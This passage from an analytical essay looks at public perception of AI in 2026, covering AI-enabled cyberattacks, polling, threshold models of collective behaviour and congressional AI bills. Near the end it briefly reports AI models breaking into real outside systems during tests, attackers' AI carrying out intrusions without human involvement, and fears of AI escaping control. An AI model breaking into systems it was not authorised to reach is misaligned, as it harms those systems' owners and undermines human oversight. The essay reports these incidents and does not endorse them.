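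A month later, attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays British pensions and benefits. Millions lost access to its online services, and a senior minister warned that such attacks could become more frequent, according to The News International's *UK senior minister warns of risk of more cyber-attacks* (2026). Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, then told Times Radio that "we're heading for something potentially as dramatic as Covid". Vighi (2026), in *Preparedness*, quotes the remark and lists three similarities: an attack can spread through shared software as a virus spreads through a population, it can shut down services that everyone needs, and defences are underfunded until disaster strikes.

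Most of the objections to Shumer's comparison don't apply here. The institutions that slow a hospital's adoption of AI do little to slow an attack on the hospital, and the victims include pensioners who have never used a chatbot. The pace is also closer to that of the virus. Daily breach reports in Japan rose about fivefold between September and early October. If that growth was exponential, reports doubled roughly every ten days, but two averages aren't enough to show that it was.

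People also have a selfish reason to respond. A company that repairs its software protects itself and removes one place from which attackers could reach others, much as people who stayed at home in 2020 protected their neighbours as well as themselves. Software makers can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, whereas the first COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year to become available. But rushed repairs can cause outages, and human attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working.

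The DWP attack is weak evidence that AI resembles the pandemic. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, called it "AI-enabled" without explaining what the AI had done, and his office said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) notes that nobody had said publicly how the attackers got in or which agency had made the assessment. Payments continued, and the department had found no evidence of lost customer data. Burnham reacted quickly to the warning, ordering a review of every department's defences within days, but it is too early to know whether the review will lead to repairs.

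Vighi accepts the similarities but is suspicious of the comparison. He thinks that talk of preparedness treats the symptoms and leaves the economic system that created the risk unchanged, while fear of a "digital pandemic" brings business to security firms. Those firms have as real a conflict of interest as Shumer does. But following the security advice takes less extra effort than following his, because the National Cyber Security Centre has found that attackers mostly exploit old weaknesses, which organisations ought to repair whether or not a larger wave of attacks comes.

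February 2020 is therefore a poor guide to when AI will change most people's jobs, though Shumer may well be right that many will notice the change late. It is a much better guide to AI-enabled attacks, which can reach people who never chose to use AI, and can do so before their institutions have prepared. These attacks resemble the pandemic in how the harm spreads and how late people react, but not yet in scale. In Britain, pensions were still being paid, whereas attacks as dramatic as COVID-19 would have to stop payments, hospitals or power in many countries for weeks.

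## When public perception catches up with AI

Shumer expects most people to notice AI's effects late, as they did with COVID-19. But by September 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, so in one sense most of them had already noticed.

Catching up can mean hearing about AI's progress, believing that it will matter, ranking it above other worries, or acting on it. Suppose a bookkeeper reads in March that AI has passed an accounting exam, and decides in June that software will probably take over half her work within five years. In November she still votes on grocery prices, and she signs up for a course only the following spring, after a colleague loses his job. A pollster could date her change of mind differently depending on which of these the poll measured. The order can also differ, for example if her employer makes her use AI long before she thinks it matters.

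### What the polls measure

Most Americans have used AI. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share who never used it in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November.

Most Americans also believe that AI will matter, and they expect to dislike the result. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 7 in 10 Americans thought in March that AI would cut jobs, and a slight majority thought it was developing faster than they had expected. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that more adults expected AI to harm them and society than to help. Experts disagree with the public. Eileen Yam of Pew discussed its surveys of both groups in a September 2025 podcast interview, and the host, Wiblin, describes the gap between a wary public and optimistic AI insiders as "night and day".

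The 64% comes from a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow. Earlier polls gave similar figures. In February, 63% chose "too quickly" in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), as did 71% in a YouGov poll in early May (YouGov, 2026).

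These figures don't show a clear trend, partly because the pollsters offered different answer options. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. Among the rest, 75% thought in February that AI was advancing too quickly, which would mean that concern had fallen by September. Among all respondents, concern rose by one point. Neither comparison shows a surge over the spring and summer, when AI improved a great deal. The September poll came too early to reflect the November outages.

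It is harder to tell how AI ranks among people's concerns. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many called it important to protect workers. About half said the same of promoting innovation. But respondents could call every goal important without having to choose between them. Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 about their hopes and fears for AI, and job loss was the most common fear in every state, at 64%. That result ranks fears about AI against each other, but doesn't show whether a voter would put AI ahead of rent or health care.

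Action lags furthest behind. NORC found that the share of adults who use AI daily at work rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025. Shumer recommends using AI, but many of these people were probably just doing what their employer asked. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, said he could picture self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night, and that his main concern about AI was people losing their jobs, including him. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. Theusch already knows about the threat, believes it is real and worries about it, so more information would not change much for him.

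Worry about AI is already widespread in late 2026, whereas most Americans had yet to worry about COVID-19 in February 2020. But people worried about AI have no remedy as obvious as staying at home was during the pandemic.

### What Americans expect by 2030

The best evidence of how much change people expect is a survey that Korinek and colleagues ran in August 2026 to go with their economic scenarios. They asked 10,980 adults when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The table shows the answers for four of them.

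| Task | Already | By 2027 | By 2030 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine business emails and documents | 53% | 65% | 75% | 19% |
| A working software product | 24% | 38% | 58% | 27% |
| A small online business with no employees | 19% | 32% | 52% | 32% |
| A Nobel-level scientific discovery | 12% | 22% | 39% | 40% |

Other questions covered how much people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would take to find new jobs. The median adult expected AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of the work it could do, and to save a third of the time on such work. The median adult also expected a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with three in normal times.

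Korinek and colleagues then ran each person's answers through their model. In the median result for 2030, GDP was 8.6% higher than it would be without AI, cognitive employment was 4.2% lower than in mid-2026, and unemployment was 4.6%. This is close to the middle scenario of their three, which matches banks' and consultancies' 2023 forecasts. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that about one in ten respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario.

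Those GDP figures came from the model, though, not from the survey respondents. For everything the survey did not ask about, such as how quickly wages adjust, the model used the middle scenario's values, which makes it less surprising that the median came out near the middle. The results also rest on the 3,259 people who answered all five questions. The other 70% were unsure at least once, and they may better represent public opinion.

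Answers also varied widely around the median. The middle half implied GDP gains of 3% to 19%, and about 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on tasks suited to it.

Many people do seem to be behind on what AI can do. Only 22% expected a Nobel-level discovery by the end of 2027, and 40% thought it would never happen. Three months later, Claude and a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but it is hard to think of a result that would come closer. It would be unfair to call the public complacent about jobs, because the median answers imply a much larger effect than anyone has yet measured.

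### Whether free versions explain the gap

In his Fortune (2026) essay, Shumer partly blames outdated free versions of AI for the gap between perception and reality. If that were the main reason, people with the newest models should rate today's AI much more highly than everyone else.

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) put most of the same questions to Anthropic staff, who presumably have access to good models. According to a Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the 1,334 staff and the public had similar views of what AI can do now. They disagreed about the future. While 91% of staff expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, 39% of the public did. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

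This result counts against Shumer's explanation, but another partly supports it. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. The staff's answers implied 17.1% growth in 2030, and the public's implied 5.4%. According to the Korean summary, beliefs about time savings explained more of this gap than any other answer. Personal experience therefore seems to matter. It is less clear whether the subscription does, because many of the staff write software, which suits AI unusually well, and people who expect little from AI seldom apply to work at Anthropic.

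Among both the staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues' survey therefore suggests that typical workers would come to share the staff's expectations about unemployment if AI began to do most of their work. But the staff have a financial interest in AI and may be wrong about 2030, so the gap between their expectations and the public's doesn't show how wrong the public is.

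Fear of job loss doesn't fit Shumer's explanation either. In Anthropic's survey of 52,000 people, 54% of those who used AI daily at work feared that it would eliminate jobs, compared with 70% of those who did not use it at work. If ignorance of AI made people complacent, the second group should have been less worried. The comparison can't show that using AI reduces fear, since people with secure jobs may be quicker to try it.

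Using AI only for easy tasks can also mislead people about what it can do. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, call the technology underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory. Someone who asks AI to tidy up emails will barely notice the difference between a model that can do only that and one that can also break into a company's network. A better subscription would not help, because tidying emails is too easy to show the difference. A researcher could test Shumer's claim directly by taking a thousand free users, giving a random half of them a paid account for six months, and asking everyone the same questions before and after.

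### Why opinion can shift suddenly

The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how two nearly identical crowds can behave very differently. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join in before that person does. Imagine 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without any encouragement. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins. There are now two rioters, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

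If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first rioter would still break a window, but nobody would be willing to be the second, and the riot would end with one person. This change raises the average threshold from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter pointed out that a newspaper would describe the original crowd as a mob of radicals and the changed one as solid citizens with one troublemaker.

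In one version of the model, slowly accumulating evidence can produce a sudden shift. Suppose a legislature has 100 members, and each will back a strict AI law once enough colleagues do. The number of colleagues required varies between members, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12, and each new piece of evidence about AI lowers everyone's threshold a little.

| Average threshold | Members who back the law |
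|---|---|
| 40 | 0 |
| 35 | 0 |
| 30 | 1 |
| 25 | 4 |
| 24 | 100 |

Evidence that lowers the average from 40 to 25 wins over four members, and lowering it one more point wins over the other 96. At 25, the four supporters are too few to bring in a fifth, but at 24 there are always enough to bring in the next member. A journalist looking for the cause would probably credit whatever happened that week, which might be minor, with a change that took years of evidence.

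The model applies to what people do in public. People can answer an anonymous poll without waiting for others to go first, so polls can show a worried majority for a long time while politicians, employers and neighbours carry on as before. The economist Timur Kuran used a similar argument to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many participants. People had kept their opinions private and did not know how many others shared them.

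However, nobody can observe thresholds in advance, so either outcome can be explained afterwards by assuming that thresholds were low enough for a sudden shift or too high for one. The model shows that behaviour can change suddenly without a sudden change in evidence, but it cannot predict when this will happen.

### The fire alarm debate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event would ever make people agree that it was time to act. In Yudkowsky's view, smoke already gives people evidence of a fire, and an alarm adds common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving the building. He expected that after each AI breakthrough, respected people would say that human-level AI was still far away, and anyone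 who disagreed would risk embarrassment.

His main evidence was an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, published in 1968. They asked male students to fill in a questionnaire, then let smoke into the room through a vent and waited up to six minutes. Of 24 students who were alone, 75% went to report the smoke. Ten others each sat with two actors who ignored it, and only one of the ten reported it. Latané and Darley also put 24 students in eight groups of three, with no actors. If each had acted as he would have alone, somebody would have reported the smoke in 98% of the groups. Somebody reported it in only three of the eight, or 38%.

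Students who stayed put coughed, rubbed their eyes and waved the smoke away from their papers. Afterwards they said they had taken it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. So they had concluded from the calm of the people around them that there was no fire, rather than hiding a clear belief in one to save face. The groups were few and the participants were all students, but the difference is large.

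Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts work on discontinuities, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She agreed that people in groups often respond badly to ambiguous danger, partly because they are ashamed to seem afraid. But she doubted that they need one unmistakable signal to overcome this. People have acted on many risks without an alarm. A survey, an open letter or a worried colleague can make concern slightly more respectable, and a person in the smoky room can help by saying that the smoke looks dangerous.

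The events of 2026 fit Grace's account better. Almost two thirds of adults think AI is developing too fast, so fearing it is no longer embarrassing. No single event caused this, and the figure was about as high in February as in September. Yudkowsky was right that people would not agree on a signal, as Aaronson's complaint about moving goalposts shows, but a society can become worried without agreeing on one. Yudkowsky wanted people to start working on the control of very advanced AI in time, and general unease about jobs and chatbots falls well short of that.

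### Why gradual change may not register

Research on climate suggests that people can also fail to notice a change because they get used to it. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Moore et al., 2019) used more than two billion Twitter posts to compare how often Americans mentioned the weather with how unusual the temperature was for that place and time of year. People commented on an unusual temperature at first, but stopped if it came back year after year. They seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier.

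A steady change never looks any bigger when people measure it against a baseline that moves with time. If a town warms by 0.04°C a year and people compare each summer with the one five years before, the difference is always 0.2°C, even after a century in which the town has warmed by 4°C. The difference would grow only if the warming sped up. Similarly, someone who compares each AI model with last year's will see a year's worth of improvement every time, and may report every year that AI has got a bit better.

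Moore and colleagues also looked at the mood of the posts and found that extreme temperatures kept making people unhappier even after they had stopped remarking on them. If the same is true at work, fewer complaints about AI would be weak evidence that workers had accepted it. Graduates who have never known an easy job market may not mention how hard it is to find a first job.

The way a change is presented can make it more noticeable. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Grace Liu and colleagues showed participants one of two graphs about a town with a lake. One showed the town's winter temperatures, which rose slowly and unevenly. The other showed whether the lake had frozen each winter. Both graphs described the same warming, but on a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the temperatures rated the effect of climate change at about 6.6 on average,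 while people who saw the lake data rated it at about 7.5. The lake graph gave them the impression that the climate had shifted abruptly, although it had not.

News about AI comes in both forms. A success rate that rises by ten percentage points a year is like the temperature, and a famous theorem that AI has or hasn't proved is like the lake. The second kind is easier to remember, but it makes progress look sudden, just as a pass mark does. A reader who knows only that AI has proved the theorem can't tell how close it was a year earlier, and so has little idea what will come next.

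### What moved institutions in 2026

On 13 July, a group called We Must Act Now published a warning signed by more than 200 economists and technology experts, including over a dozen Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to China Daily's *Tech experts, economists warn of rapid AI disruption* (2026), the signatories said AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could then transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They said economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to steer it.

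Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped to organise it, spoke of "a notable change in the profession" but still saw a big gap. The same article quotes Daron Acemoglu, whose published estimate of AI's effect on GDP is slightly below Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario. He warned that it would be very costly for people's livelihoods if AI did what robots had done to manufacturing, but faster.

No shock to jobs had occurred by July, so these economists were responding to accumulated evidence and to forecasts. Their statement also illustrates thresholds, since an economist who would have been embarrassed to sign such a warning alone risks little by signing below a dozen Nobel laureates.

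Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In October, Ortutay and Sanders wrote that the risk of AI escaping human control, once science fiction, was becoming a more pressing concern, and that even the leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed the same month that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, among other things.

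President Trump's language about the danger of AI changed a good deal between September and November, but his position on regulation changed very little. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Three weeks later he announced a task force on superintelligence under the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. But on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

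Members of Congress proposed going further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals they had put forward by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and has one Republican backer. None has become law.

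General public opinion had hardly moved since February, so it can't explain why all this happened in the second half of the year. The incidents explain the timing better, at least for the subpoenas. But they were themselves a product of the gradual progress that the economists had been watching, because models first had to become capable of breaking into a company's systems. In the example of the legislature, the evidence brings the average threshold down to 25 and an incident supplies the last point, but the same incident would have achieved nothing if the average had been 35.

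The midterm elections make it harder to credit either cause. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres were prominent in major races, so some members of Congress may have taken up AI because voters were angry about construction nearby. Observing how Congress responds to a comparable incident in a year without an election could help separate the causes.

### Whether attention lasts

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle that many public issues go through. A dramatic event alarms people, and they demand a solution. Then they find out how much they would have to give up for it, get discouraged or bored, and turn to a newer issue, even though the problem is often no smaller than before.

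AI may hold people's attention longer than most issues because it keeps producing new events. During the outages of November 2026, VandeHei and Allen described most Americans as baffled and alarmed. They expected the disruption to last for months. Google had reported attackers whose AI found weaknesses and carried out attacks with no human involved. But if people adjust to outages as they do to warm winters, a failure that would have made headlines in 2025 could pass without comment in 2028.

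Party loyalty could also divide the worried majority. In YouGov's poll of late May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, two weeks after Trump's remark about a hoax, the shares were 76% and 54%, which widened the gap from 5 points to 22. Some of that increase may come from differences between the two polls, but it fits Wei Dai's prediction of a partisan split. For now, similar shares of both parties want the government to keep AI under human control. Neither party has much of an advantage on the issue, since 39% of adults trust neither to handle AI well.

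Fading public attention most harms measures that take a long time. Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would start 18 months after it became law. If public interest halved every three months, less than 2% would remain by then, and companies that wanted weaker rules would face little opposition while officials were still writing the rules. Measures that people take only once are much less vulnerable to fading attention. VandeHei and Allen advise readers to reset their passwords, keep some cash at home and buy basic emergency supplies, which would all still be useful after everyone stopped thinking about AI.

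Congress has until early January 2027, when its current term ends, to pass its pending bills. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again, after the election and two months after the November outages.
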